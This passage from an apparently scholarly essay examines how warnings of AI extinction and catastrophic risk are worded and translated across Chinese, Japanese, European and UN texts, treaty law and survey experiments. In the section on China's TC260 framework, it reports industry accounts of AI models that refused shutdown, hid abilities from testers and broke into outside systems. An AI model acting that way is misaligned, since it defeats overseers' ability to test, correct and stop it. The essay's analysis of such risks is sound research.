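Zeng explained the statement in an article that *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, published in English on 4 June. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs, reprinted it as *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*. In this version Zeng writes "existential risks" six times and "human survival" five times, but never uses "extinction" or quotes the statement. Both titles are also milder than the statement, which warned of extinction. The reprint's title refers to "catastrophic risks", and the newspaper's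 headline was about regulations to "ensure future human safety".

Zeng writes that pandemics, nuclear war and AI are all hard to predict, concern all of humankind and can kill on a wide scale. In the long term, a superintelligence might see people as people see ants and compete with them for resources. Zeng considers the short-term danger more urgent. In Zeng's view, existing AI processes information without understanding what life and death are, so it could make an error that threatens human survival before anyone noticed. It could also aggravate hostility between people or control lethal weapons. Zeng asks developers to find and solve as many safety problems as they can, and proposes a global AI safety committee that includes every country.

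One phrase in the article suggests that it may have been drafted in Chinese. Zeng writes that AI does not understand what “survival risks means”. English writers on the subject rarely use “survival risk”, but it is a word-for-word translation of 生存风险, the standard Chinese term for existential risk. If the article was translated from a Chinese draft that used this term throughout, the draft had the word for survival wherever the English has “existential”. The phrase could also come from a Chinese speaker writing directly in English.

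Six weeks later Zeng did use the word, telling the Security Council in English that both near-term and long-term AI “carry a risk of causing human extinction”, because nobody had yet found a way to protect people from an AI that exploits human weaknesses. The UN's Chinese translation, 有可能导致人类灭绝 (“may cause human extinction”), is about as strong. *Global Times* printed the remarks the next day. The passage MIRI quotes from it describes a risk of AI “replacing and causing the extinction of humankind”, which is slightly harsher than the UN's wording because it mentions replacement as well.

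The July printing makes it unlikely that Zeng or the newspaper had a general policy of avoiding the word "extinction". The different purposes of the two texts could explain the difference in wording. In June Zeng was answering the suspicion that the signatories wanted to obstruct AI, and he insisted several times that the aim was its "steady and healthy development". In July his audience was a council that deals with war, where a word for mass death was less out of place. An editor could also have softened the June article.

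In an interview before the statement, Zeng used a term that a translator could easily mistake for "existential risk". 沈 (2023) asked Zeng in May, for the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报, why the March letter calling for a pause in AI research deserved support. Zeng answered that large models develop so fast that within weeks they could turn potential risks into 实存风险. Japanese philosophers use the same characters for *Existenz*, and a Japanese reader might well take the term to mean "existential risk". In Zeng's answer, the contrast with "potential" shows that it means a risk that is already present. Zeng also compared the importance of the threat from AI with that of climate change, and said that governing AI was no longer an optional exam question but a compulsory one.

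### The response from Chinese officials

Later in the same Security Council debate, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, praised the insight of both guest speakers. Zhang discussed privacy, false information, inequality, jobs and misuse by terrorists, but did not mention extinction or survival. Zhang came closest when demanding that the world prevent 超出人类掌控的风险, “risks beyond human control”, make sure that machines do not kill on their own initiative, and ensure that people can always press the stop button.

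This reception was sympathetic, but it was phrased in terms of control. The ambassador's speech also objected to countries that obstruct other countries' technology to keep their own dominance, a theme that concerned the United States more than AI. An official with that complaint has reason to be wary of foreign warnings that end in calls to slow down, however they are translated.

Zeng remained in official favour after signing. MIRI lists Zeng, Xue Lan and Andrew Yao among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, founded in February 2025. By September 2026, China's main AI standards body was writing that AI systems were improving themselves at an accelerating pace and that their development might exceed human “anticipation and control”. This is close to the mechanism Zeng feared, though the quoted passage does not mention extinction. The standards body may have been responding to new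 evidence about AI rather than to the 2023 statement.

Some objections did reach Chinese readers, also in translation. Bove's article reports that some experts thought talk of future extinction would backfire while AI was already spreading misinformation and bias. Others suspected chief executives such as Altman of raising the subject to distract the public from those problems, but neither group objected to the word 灭绝 itself.

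### Objections in Europe and Japan

Critics made the same complaints in English on the day of the statement, before any translation could have influenced them. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) questioned the statement's ranking of the danger, and in their subtitle they traced the greatest risks to the people who control a technology. Similar objections elsewhere are therefore poor evidence of a bad translation.

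Von der Leyen's speech drew criticism from Italy. *La Presidente von der Leyen e il “rischio di estinzione da IA”*, a post on the mailing list of the Nexa Center, a research centre in Turin, calls the speech *un caso da manuale di cattura del regolatore*, a textbook case of regulatory capture, in which an authority comes to serve the industry it should supervise. The writer was judging the original English, which the post reproduces, and objected to who had supplied the words. The suspicion had some basis. DW recalled that Altman had recently threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe over the EU's planned AI rules before partly retracting the threat. A company head who warns of extinction while resisting a particular law may still be sincere, since the law could be badly designed, but the combination gave critics an easy argument.

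The fullest critique from Germany is by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology; Bareis also works at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland. They searched two academic databases for articles on AI and existential risk, found 233, and reviewed 81 after removing duplicates and unsuitable papers. They found bold claims with little support, definitions that treat AI as a rival human, and little attention to the power of large technology companies. They argue that nobody can prove or disprove the futures these articles describe, so researchers should ask how plausible they are and examine the conditions that would have to hold for them to occur.

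They object to the claim and to its supporters, including Musk, Altman, Bostrom and Ord, whom they associate with alarmism and the pursuit of money and influence. They cite von der Leyen, who they say “literally echoed” the center's warning, as evidence that the idea already shapes policy. Given what she proposed, her speech is weak evidence of that influence.

Unlike most of these critics, Bareis and colleagues also object to the wording. They describe a “rhetorical escalation” through terms such as “existential”, “going rogue” and “apocalyptic”, and they look for metaphors and exaggerations that make a speculative future seem likely. Their objection isn't about translation, since they included only papers in English and find the terms too dramatic, whereas a reader misled by the German *existenziell* would find them too tame or too private. Their databases leave out the public letters and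 most of the blogs and books where the debate takes place. Their search ended in September 2024, so the review can't settle whether later evidence makes a loss of control more plausible.

The organisers had anticipated the argument about priorities. In the press release they call it crucial to address the harms that AI already causes, and add that people must also have the foresight to prepare for later ones. The two aims are compatible in principle, but critics reply that attention and money are limited. Experiments can test whether warnings of extinction draw concern away from present harms.

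In France the dispute was over the claim and the motives behind it, as in Pajot's study for Ifri. Eminent French computer scientists were divided: Joseph Sifakis of Grenoble, who won the Turing Award in 2007, signed the statement, but Yann Le Cun did not. Both men can read English, so the French translation of "extinction" can't explain their disagreement. At the Security Council, the French representative said that France believed AI could play a decisive part in keeping the peace, for example by making peacekeepers safer.

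Takei, Japan's minister at the same debate, offered the motto “instead of worrying, deal with it”. Takei argued that humans can and should control AI, and discussed the rule of law and military uses. Speaking in English shortly after Zeng, the minister did not address the warning of extinction. One minister's speech is weak evidence of Japanese public opinion, but it is consistent with the government's AI law, which is mainly about promoting the technology.

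The other delegates heard Zeng's plain warning of extinction in a room with professional interpreters, but mostly talked about something else. Mozambique came closest to addressing it, proposing a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI poses an existential risk. Brazil's representative thought it too early to see AI mainly as a matter of war and peace. The Swiss delegate quoted a different line of Zeng's, that AI should never pretend to be human.

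### Two warnings of 2025

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that went beyond asking for the risk to be made a priority. Its signatories, including Hinton and Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until there is strong “public buy-in”. The call itself contains no word for harm. “Extinction” appears only in the introduction, at the end of a list of concerns that begins with people becoming economically obsolete and includes the loss of freedom and control.

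A month earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI had published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title does not use the words "risk", "extinction" or "may".

| Warning | Who is harmed | How likely it sounds | What the writers want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Everyone, by implication | A “risk”, of no stated size | A global priority |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Workers, citizens, nations, perhaps everyone | Concerns, with extinction only “potential” | A ban until two conditions hold |
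| Yudkowsky and Soares's title, 2025 | “Everyone” | Certain, if anyone builds it | That nobody builds it |

The hardest phrase to translate in the October statement is “buy-in”, which means that people accept a plan and feel some commitment to it. A German translator could write *Zustimmung* (“approval”), which suggests a vote, or *Akzeptanz* (“acceptance”), which may mean only that people put up with it. The choice affects how long the ban would last. The list of harms is easier, provided the translator keeps “extinction” at the end and “potential” in front of it. Headline writers who want one word from the list will probably choose “extinction”.

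The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the simplest words of any of these warnings, but a literal translation still has to add or lose something. The usual German word for “if”, *wenn*, also means “when”, so *Wenn jemand es baut, sterben alle* could be read as assuming that somebody will build it. That is more fatalistic than the authors intend, since they hope nobody will. *Falls* (“in case”) would remove the ambiguity but sounds bureaucratic in a title. French has to give “it” a gender, and the feminine *la* points to *l'intelligence artificielle*, which makes “it” a little less mysterious than in English. In Spanish, *todos morirán* means “they will all die”, while *todos moriremos* means “we will all die”, which includes the author and the reader.

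The literal Chinese translation of “everyone dies”, 所有人都会死, can also mean that all people are mortal. The plain word for dying can therefore bring to mind the old question of how to live with death, whereas with the calques of “existential” the philosophical term does so. The first half of the title rules out that reading. A publisher could avoid it entirely by writing 人类灭绝 (“humanity becomes extinct”), but would lose the bluntness of “dies”. Japanese offers a similar choice between みんな死ぬ (“everybody dies”), which a child might say, and 人類は絶滅する (“humankind becomes extinct”), which sounds like a biology textbook.

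## “Catastrophic” in declarations and official translations

When governments write jointly about the dangers of AI, they usually use no stronger word than “catastrophic”. World leaders accepted “existential risks” in the Pact for the Future, but in a paragraph that does not mention AI. Officials can agree to “catastrophic” more easily because it has no philosophical sense and suits emergency planning, as it did in the scientists' Venice statement.

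### The Bletchley Declaration

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, attended by the European Union and 28 countries, including China, the United States, France and Japan. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes a “potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm”, deliberate or unintentional, from the “most significant capabilities” of the most advanced models.

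A Bloomberg report in Fortune (2023) quoted a draft of the sentence from two weeks earlier, dated 16 October, which described “significant, even catastrophic” harm from the models' “most dangerous capabilities”. The final text keeps “catastrophic” but changes “significant” harm to “serious”, which is a little worse. It also calls the capabilities “significant”, which may just mean important, so the sentence no longer describes the technology as dangerous.

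"Even" marks catastrophic harm as the extreme case, above serious harm. Without it, "serious, catastrophic harm" would describe one kind of harm that is both. French, Chinese and Japanese can all keep this distinction naturally, though the effect varies. The phrases below are ordinary equivalents and do not come from any ministry's translation.

- French: *des dommages graves, voire catastrophiques*. *Voire* means “or even” and is common in official prose. On its own, as an old-fashioned reply, *Voire !* means “that remains to be seen”, but nobody would hear that doubt in the middle of a sentence.
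- Chinese: 严重甚至灾难性的危害. 甚至 means “even” or “to the point of”, and it marks the second item as the extreme one, as in English.
- Japanese: 深刻な、さらには壊滅的な被害. さらには means “and furthermore”, so the harm still gets worse but the reader loses some of the surprise. 壊滅的 (*kaimetsuteki*, “devastating”) contains the 滅 of 滅亡, the fall of a state. Newspapers use it for a town after a tsunami.

A careless translator could drop 甚至 ("even") and merge the two levels of harm, as the UN's Chinese record merged the catastrophic and existential risks António Guterres referred to.

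The Bletchley Declaration uses milder language about control. It mentions “unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent”, and an “issue” may be only a technical difficulty. A literal Chinese translation would be 控制问题 (“control problems”). Chinese officials accepted the declaration's wording, but have since preferred the stronger 失控 (“loss of control”) in their own texts.

English readers disagreed about how much the governments had conceded. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI at Cambridge, saw an international consensus on the potential for “catastrophic harms” if developers do not make safety a priority (*Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, 2023), though the declaration's sentence does not include that condition. A commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, graded the wording “maybe B+” and pointed out that it stops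 short of AI takeover or everyone dying. Both readings are fair, because “catastrophic” has no agreed threshold and each government could have signed with a different number of deaths in mind.

### The Seoul texts in Japanese

Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). China signed neither.

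Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the leaders' declaration in Japanese under the heading 仮訳, “provisional translation”. Officials and lawyers can tell from this label that the leaders agreed to the English text and that the ministry does not stand behind every word of the Japanese. Newspaper readers are likely to skip the label and take the Japanese as the text Japan signed.

“Frontier AI” becomes 最先端AI in this translation. 最先端 means “the very leading edge”, and advertisers use it for new phones and medical equipment. The English “frontier” is also flattering, but unlike 最先端 it can suggest unexplored and possibly dangerous territory.

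The version of the ministers' statement from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications uses a stronger verb than the English. In English the ministers find it imperative to “guard against the full spectrum of AI risks”, while in Japanese it is essential to “prevent” (予防する) every AI risk. People use 予防 for vaccination and fire prevention, where the aim is to stop the harm from ever happening.

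The ministers also wrote of “severe” risks and agreed to work on thresholds for counting a risk as severe. “Severe” is weaker than “catastrophic” in ordinary English, but a threshold would give it an exact meaning, which “catastrophic” lacked in the Bletchley Declaration.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the latest edition, and more than 100 experts contributed to it, including Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng Yi as authors. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser. The experts had full control of the content and didn't need governments to approve the wording, so the report could use stronger words than a declaration.

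The 2025 edition did so in its passage on loss of control, which it defined as a hypothetical future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. It added that some experts consider it credible that the outcome could be as bad as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. The 2024 *Science* article used almost the same phrase, which Tsinghua University had already translated exactly, as 人类被边缘化或灭绝. The French is *la marginalisation ou l'extinction de l'humanité*, and Japanese can use 絶滅, the biologists' word, for “extinction”.

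“Loss of control” is harder to translate than “extinction”, although French, Chinese and Japanese all have an everyday term for it. French newspapers write *perte de contrôle* when a driver skids off the road. The Chinese 失控 can describe a skid, a crowd or somebody's temper. Japanese engineers use 制御不能 (“impossible to control”) for a machine or a reactor. In ordinary use, none of these terms implies that control is lost permanently. The report's definition does, so readers who see only the term may miss how severe the outcome is. A translator also has to use the same term throughout. If 失控 in one chapter became 失去控制 (“to lose control”) in the next, readers might not realise that the definition still applied. A published glossary would prevent this and let outsiders check the translator's choices.

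Even an English summary can soften the report. In *International AI safety report 2026*, a page last updated in June 2026, Australia's industry department describes three kinds of harm: malicious use, such as cyberattacks; malfunctions, such as misleading information; and risks to whole systems, such as the labour market. The page does not use the words “catastrophic”, “extinction” or “loss of control”. The report's experts class loss of control as a malfunction, so the department illustrated that category with one of its mildest examples. The page is short and meant for a general audience, but an Australian who reads only this summary will learn less about the worst risks than a Chinese reader of the *Science* translation.

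### The Elders' declaration in Chinese

The Elders are a group of former heads of state and other public figures whom Nelson Mandela brought together. In March 2026 they issued a declaration on AI with scientists and writers, and published a Chinese version, *各国政府必须立即采取行动，为公共利益管理人工智能* (2026) (“Governments must act immediately to manage AI in the public interest”).

The strongest phrase in the Elders' text is 灾难性后果, “catastrophic consequences”. The scientists' Venice statement uses the same phrase for the consequences of superhuman AI for all of humanity, and the signatories of both texts include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Mary Robinson. The Elders' sentence is 生物、化学和核风险可能造成灾难性后果, “biological, chemical and nuclear risks may cause catastrophic consequences”. It follows a complaint that armed forces have put commercial AI into weapons too early. AI is in the background, and the sentence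 does not specify the victims. The claim is also hedged twice, with 风险 (“risks”) and 可能 (“may”).

The declaration describes present harms with much more certainty. It states that military AI has 已经 (“already”) led to breaches of international law, and that AI is encouraging mass surveillance and draining water reserves in dry regions. It also states that the gap in governance is turning into a 危机 (“crisis”). Neither 灭绝 (“extinction”) nor 生存风险 (“survival risk”) appears in the text.

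The list of signatories probably explains the balance. Bengio, Russell and Zeng Yi have all signed warnings of extinction, while Kate Crawford and Lucy Suchman are known for criticising the harm AI already does and the claims of its makers. They could all accept that a biological or nuclear attack would be catastrophic. In the declaration they also ask for 人工智能安全 (“AI safety”) to cover social, political and economic effects, which would have been hard to include in a text devoted to extinction.

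### China's safety framework

On 14 September 2026 TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards, released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) prints the full Chinese text followed by an English one. The committee translates its own work. The English text of the 2024 version, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, reached European standards experts with a note that TC260 had supplied it.

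The framework does mention human survival. Its preface and principles contain several phrases about severity, and the introduction to its list of risks contains one more.

| Chinese | Literal meaning | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| 灾难性风险 | disaster-type risks | General principles: something for which to study shared rules |
| 危害……人类生存发展的风险 | risks that harm human survival and development | First principle: the last of four things to protect |
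| 失控 | loss of control | Fifth principle: something to prevent |
| 脱离人类控制 | getting free of human control | Classification of risks: a possible effect on society |
| 超出人类的预判和掌控 | going beyond human foresight and control | Preface: an open question |

In its first principle, TC260 calls for timely measures against risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security and 人类生存发展, “human survival and development”. Because it includes development, this phrase is closer than 生存风险 (“survival risk”) to Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which also covers the loss of humanity's future. Unlike his definition, the phrase does not require that loss to be permanent.

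But 生存 and 发展 are also a stock pair in Chinese politics. The government calls the rights to 生存 and 发展 the most basic human rights, and its own translators render the first as the right to “subsistence”. Many Chinese readers will therefore see a familiar formula about people being able to live and prosper. The phrase can cover extinction, but readers can understand it without thinking of extinction. 灭绝 does not appear in the preface or the principles.

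The TC260 principles mention 灾难性风险 (“catastrophic risks”) once, in a sentence that also calls innovation the first priority. TC260 promises to “actively study” common rules for dealing with such risks. The principles give no threshold for “catastrophic”. They propose grading risks by how intelligent an AI system is, and where and how widely people use it.

Loss of control gets more attention, in wording that TC260 appears to have copied from a speech Xi Jinping gave in July 2026. In the official English quoted by MIRI, Xi asked for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and keep AI “always under human control”. The fifth principle lists the same items in the same order and ends with the same aim, 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, had already noted growing concern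 about loss of control in the previous version, so the concern probably predates the speech.

As in Chinese news reports, 失控 covers very different events. In the fifth principle it refers to AI agents whose behaviour gets out of hand. In a passage on robots that work in groups, 单体失控 refers to a single machine that goes wrong in a warehouse or on a production line and may cause a chain of accidents, though an engineer can switch it off. For the more general danger, TC260 uses a longer phrase, 脱离人类控制 (“getting free of human control”). It says that AI affects social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, and may “even” (甚至) escape human control. “Even” marks the extreme case, as it does in the Bletchley Declaration, but here that case is a loss of control rather than a catastrophe.

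The English version of TC260's contents list makes escape from human control sound less serious than the Chinese does. TC260 puts it among 衍生安全风险, risks that derive from AI's effects on society, but the English heading for this category is “Secondary safety risks from AI”. 衍生 means “derived”, while “secondary” can also mean “less important”, so an English reader might conclude that the Chinese authorities rank escape from human control below faulty data. The matching heading on countermeasures uses the more accurate “derivative safety risks”. Other English headings follow the Chinese closely, such as “preventing loss of control” for 防范失控.

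The preface is also close in both languages. Both versions raise the question of whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. The Chinese uses 会否 (“whether or not”), and the English, as quoted by MIRI, uses “whether” and “may exceed”. Both leave the answer open and call for vigilance.

TC260 uses firmer language for events that have already happened. In a separate box, it refers to industry reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers and broke into real outside systems. It expresses doubt about whether humanity could lose control altogether, but not about whether AI can escape a test environment.

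Few Chinese readers will have met these phrases in the news. The announcement Xinhua carried contains none of the words in the table; it promises “safe and controllable” AI that benefits humankind. In a television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng was asked what set version 3.0 apart and pointed to the risks of AI agents, which can now cause harm in the physical world. Wen said the framework is guidance, not binding law, but regulators can measure companies against it.

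### When every language version is law

The texts discussed so far do not bind any state, so a Japanese translation would have no legal consequences even if it were milder than the English. The wording of a treaty does create obligations, and states often sign the same treaty in several languages.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which states concluded in 1969, deals with this in Article 33. It has four rules.

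1. If the parties have authenticated a treaty (formally fixed its text as final) in several languages, each version has equal authority, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree that one of them prevails.
2. A version in any other language counts as authentic only if the treaty provides for it or the parties agree.
3. Interpreters presume that the terms mean the same in every authentic version.
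4. If a comparison still shows a difference that the ordinary methods of interpretation do not remove, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the versions, in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

Articles 31 and 32 set out the ordinary methods. An interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and may turn to the record of the negotiations if the result is unclear or absurd. France and the United States are not parties to the convention, but the International Court of Justice regards the fourth rule as customary law, which also binds states that are not parties.

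Under these rules, the language a treaty was drafted in gets no special weight. The UN usually makes its treaties authentic in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. If an AI treaty followed this practice, its Chinese text would have the same legal authority as the English, while a Japanese or German translation would only be a convenience for readers, like the 仮訳 from Seoul.

Courts have decided disputes of this sort in different ways. In 1924 the Permanent Court of International Justice had to interpret “public control” and *contrôle public* in the mandate under which Britain governed Palestine. The French phrase was wider, because *contrôle* can mean just supervision or inspection. The court chose the narrower meaning because it fitted both versions. The same problem would arise in a treaty that required AI to stay under “human control”, since *contrôle humain* could suggest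 that people only have to check on it.

In the LaGrand case between Germany and the United States, decided in 2001, the International Court of Justice had to resolve a difference in strength between the English and French versions of its statute. The English version lets the court indicate measures that “ought to be taken” to protect a party's rights during a case, while the French has *doivent être prises*, “must be taken”. The judges found that the two versions were not in complete harmony and turned to the purpose of the statute. They held that such measures are binding, as the French wording suggests, because a court cannot settle disputes if a party may destroy the other's rights in the meantime.

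### A threshold clause

A treaty might contain this clause, authentic in English and Chinese: “Each Party shall shut down any AI system that could cause catastrophic harm.”

A Chinese version of a declaration might translate "catastrophic harm" as 特别重大危害 ("especially major harm"). A careful translator would prefer 灾难性 ("catastrophic"), but a drafter might choose 特别重大 because it is the top grade in Chinese rules on industrial accidents and so seems to match "catastrophic". An accident that kills thirty people reaches that grade.

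Tests then show that a system in one country could help an attacker cut the power to a city's hospitals, and that about forty patients would die. A neighbouring country cites the Chinese text and demands that the system be shut down, but the first country refuses, citing the English text. It argues that forty deaths would be terrible, but that nobody would call a bus crash or a hotel fire a catastrophe in a world treaty, and that researchers who study catastrophic risk have hundreds of millions of deaths in mind.

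A tribunal would first check whether the treaty gives one version priority, and here it does not. It would then presume that the two phrases mean the same thing. The clause does not refer to Chinese accident rules, so neither their figure of thirty nor the researchers' figure automatically applies. In its ordinary sense, 特别重大 can describe a disaster of any size above major. The tribunal would also look at the rest of the treaty. If the preamble mentioned pandemics and nuclear war, or another article required lesser measures for “serious harm”, either would favour a high threshold. Records of the negotiations might show that the delegates had discussed numbers.

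If a difference remained, the tribunal would decide based on the treaty's purpose. If the parties wrote the treaty to stop dangerous systems before anyone gets hurt, and a shutdown is easy to reverse, the tribunal could choose the lower threshold, much as the judges in LaGrand chose the reading that served the statute's purpose. If a shutdown is instead the treaty's last resort, after inspections and warnings have failed, the higher threshold would fit better. It would also satisfy both versions, since harm on that scale is both “catastrophic” and “especially major”. The neighbour could then lose, even though the Chinese text seemed to favour it.

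“Could cause” and its usual Chinese equivalent, 可能造成, match well, but neither specifies how likely the harm has to be. For example, a system with a one-in-a-million chance of cutting the power still “could” cause a power cut.

Drafters can avoid most of this by defining the term in the treaty, for example as an event that kills more than 10,000 people within a year. Each version would then depend much less on the associations of “catastrophic”, 灾难性 or *catastrophique*. Drafters still need to check that the numbers match across versions. The scientists' London statement has “millions of lives” in English and tens of millions in Chinese. A treaty with the same mismatch would have two equally authentic thresholds, one ten times the other. Article 79 of the Vienna Convention lets the parties correct such an error if they agree on which number they meant.

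## Experiments on how wording changes judgement

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how readers understand “existential risk” in translation. The closest precedent comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, publishes its reports in the UN's six official languages and describes probabilities with seven fixed phrases, each defined by a number. “Likely”, for example, means a probability above 66 per cent. Researchers can therefore ask readers what number they understood from a translation and compare it with the definition. They cannot do this with “catastrophic”, which has no agreed number.

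### The climate panel's probability words

In *Lost in translation*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) asked 110 psychology students in London and 84 in Shandong, China, what probability, from 0 to 100, an expert would mean by each of the IPCC's probability phrases. The Chinese students read the wording from the IPCC's official 2007 report in Chinese, and neither group saw the IPCC's definitions. The researchers then repeated the study with 80 people in Hyde Park and 105 in a park in Jinan, China.

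| English phrase | Official Chinese | IPCC's meaning | Median answer, Shandong students | Median answer, Jinan park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| virtually certain | 几乎确定 | above 99% | 86.5% | 80% |
| very likely | 很可能 | above 90% | 70% | 70% |
| likely | 可能 | above 66% | 50% | 50% |

British readers also gave answers closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intends, but by less than Chinese readers did. Excluding the phrase for even odds, the British students' answers were on average 32 points away from 50, and the Chinese students' were 20 points away. In the parks, however, the British answers varied more than the Chinese ones for the low-probability phrases. The researchers overheard one woman say that she would give “exceptionally unlikely” a high number because “exceptionally” sounded so positive.

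The official Chinese report also mistranslated “unlikely” as 不可能, which means “impossible”, and 51 per cent of the Chinese students took it to mean a probability of zero. Back-translation would have caught this error, but it would probably have missed that 可能 is weaker than “likely”, because a second translator could properly translate 可能 back as “likely”.

Chinese translators of AI warnings use 可能 for “may” and “could”. In the Venice and London statements they also used it for “likely”, as the IPCC's translators do, so the choice was conventional. But readers in Shandong and Jinan took it to mean about even odds, and Harris and colleagues cite earlier research in which Chinese speakers used it for anything from 20 to 95 per cent. A Chinese reader can't tell from 可能 alone whether the English had “could” or “likely”. The word may therefore weaken “likely”, and it may also make a remote possibility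 sound as probable as not.

The noun can also affect how likely the outcome seems. According to Harris and colleagues, earlier experiments found that people take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome is worse. If that holds for AI, a translator who replaces 生存风险 (“survival risk”) with 灭绝 (“extinction”) could make the outcome sound more likely as well as more severe, even if the verb stayed the same.

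Harris and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of translation from those of culture. The word 可能 may be weaker than “likely”, or Chinese readers may give cautious numbers whatever word is used.

### Adding numbers to the words

David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University in New York, and colleagues published a much larger study in 2014. They collected almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 24 countries, in 17 languages. Local collaborators translated and back-translated the questionnaires. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the design. Everyone read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey, with a lower and an upper bound. The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups. One group had a separate table of definitions, as in the reports. The other saw the numbers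 beside the phrase each time, as in “very likely (greater than 90%)”.

In all 25 samples, people interpreted the sentences as meaning probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Adding numbers to the words reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting on the study for the news site SciDev.Net, write that 27 per cent of answers matched the IPCC's meaning with words alone and 40 per cent with words and numbers. Readers who saw the numbers also distinguished the phrases better, and their interpretations differed less between languages.

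Oddly, 60 per cent of answers still missed the number when it was on the page. Budescu told Verma and colleagues that people may have let their own opinion of how likely the event was influence their estimates, although the researchers had stressed that they weren't asking for opinions. Similarly, a reader who finds extinction by AI absurd might take "may" to mean "almost never", in any language.

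Part of the gap also comes from the IPCC's definitions. Budescu and others derived new thresholds from how Americans ordinarily use the phrases, then applied them to the answers of Australian and British participants. With the wording of the sentences unchanged, about 40 per cent of the answers fitted the new thresholds, compared with 26 per cent for the official ones.

IPCC authors disagreed about the advice to print numbers everywhere. Shreekant Gupta thought the panel should consider it. N. H. Ravindranath saw no need, because policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to the current wording. But people who misunderstand a familiar word seldom realise it, so they are unlikely to object. Budescu calls this “an illusion of communication”.

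Adding numerical probabilities to statements about AI risk would be harder. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled Americans in June 2023, it noted that prominent people's estimates of the chance of extinction from AI ran from 2 per cent to over 90 per cent. Scientists who disagree that much can all sign a sentence that says “may”, but probably not one that also gives a number in brackets.

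The *Nature Climate Change* article *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* compares negative and positive phrases that convey similar probabilities. After a negative phrase, people mostly gave reasons why the event would not happen, and after a positive one, reasons why it would. “It is unlikely that AI will kill everyone” and “there is a small chance that AI will kill everyone” might therefore lead readers to think of different reasons, even if they assign both the same probability. A translator who swaps one form for the other may change how readers understand the warning.

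### Experiments with AI warnings

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim that talk of extinction draws concern away from present problems. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, either about AI as a threat to humanity, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

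The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. The rated impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in the second experiment, which was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests. In the third, with 4,800 people, it rose by 0.11, which is indistinguishable from no change. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

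This is good evidence against the claim about the public's concern, but it doesn't show whether the warnings draw away lawmakers' time or research money. The groups also read about different subjects, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a word, and everyone read in English.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn at random from eighteen, and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk had the lowest score of the six themes. Because people had to choose, the scores give only a relative ranking, and someone may find a message about extinction moving and still pick one about their children. The result is therefore compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's.

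The researchers, some of whom work for a foundation that campaigns on AI, suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle with dangers they have never experienced. They compared messages but did not test these explanations, which remain conjecture. The more useful result for translators is that a message's theme mattered more than its presentation. If that carries over to other languages, the choice of which danger to mention may matter more than the choice between two words for the same danger.

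The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch-based campaign group, asked 500 American and Dutch people to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, before and after they read an article or watched a video. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. The study had no control group, so some of the rise may come from asking people the same question twice within minutes, with an obvious hint in between. The organisers also didn't assign participants to a language.

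### “Extinction”, “existential” and “catastrophic” in surveys

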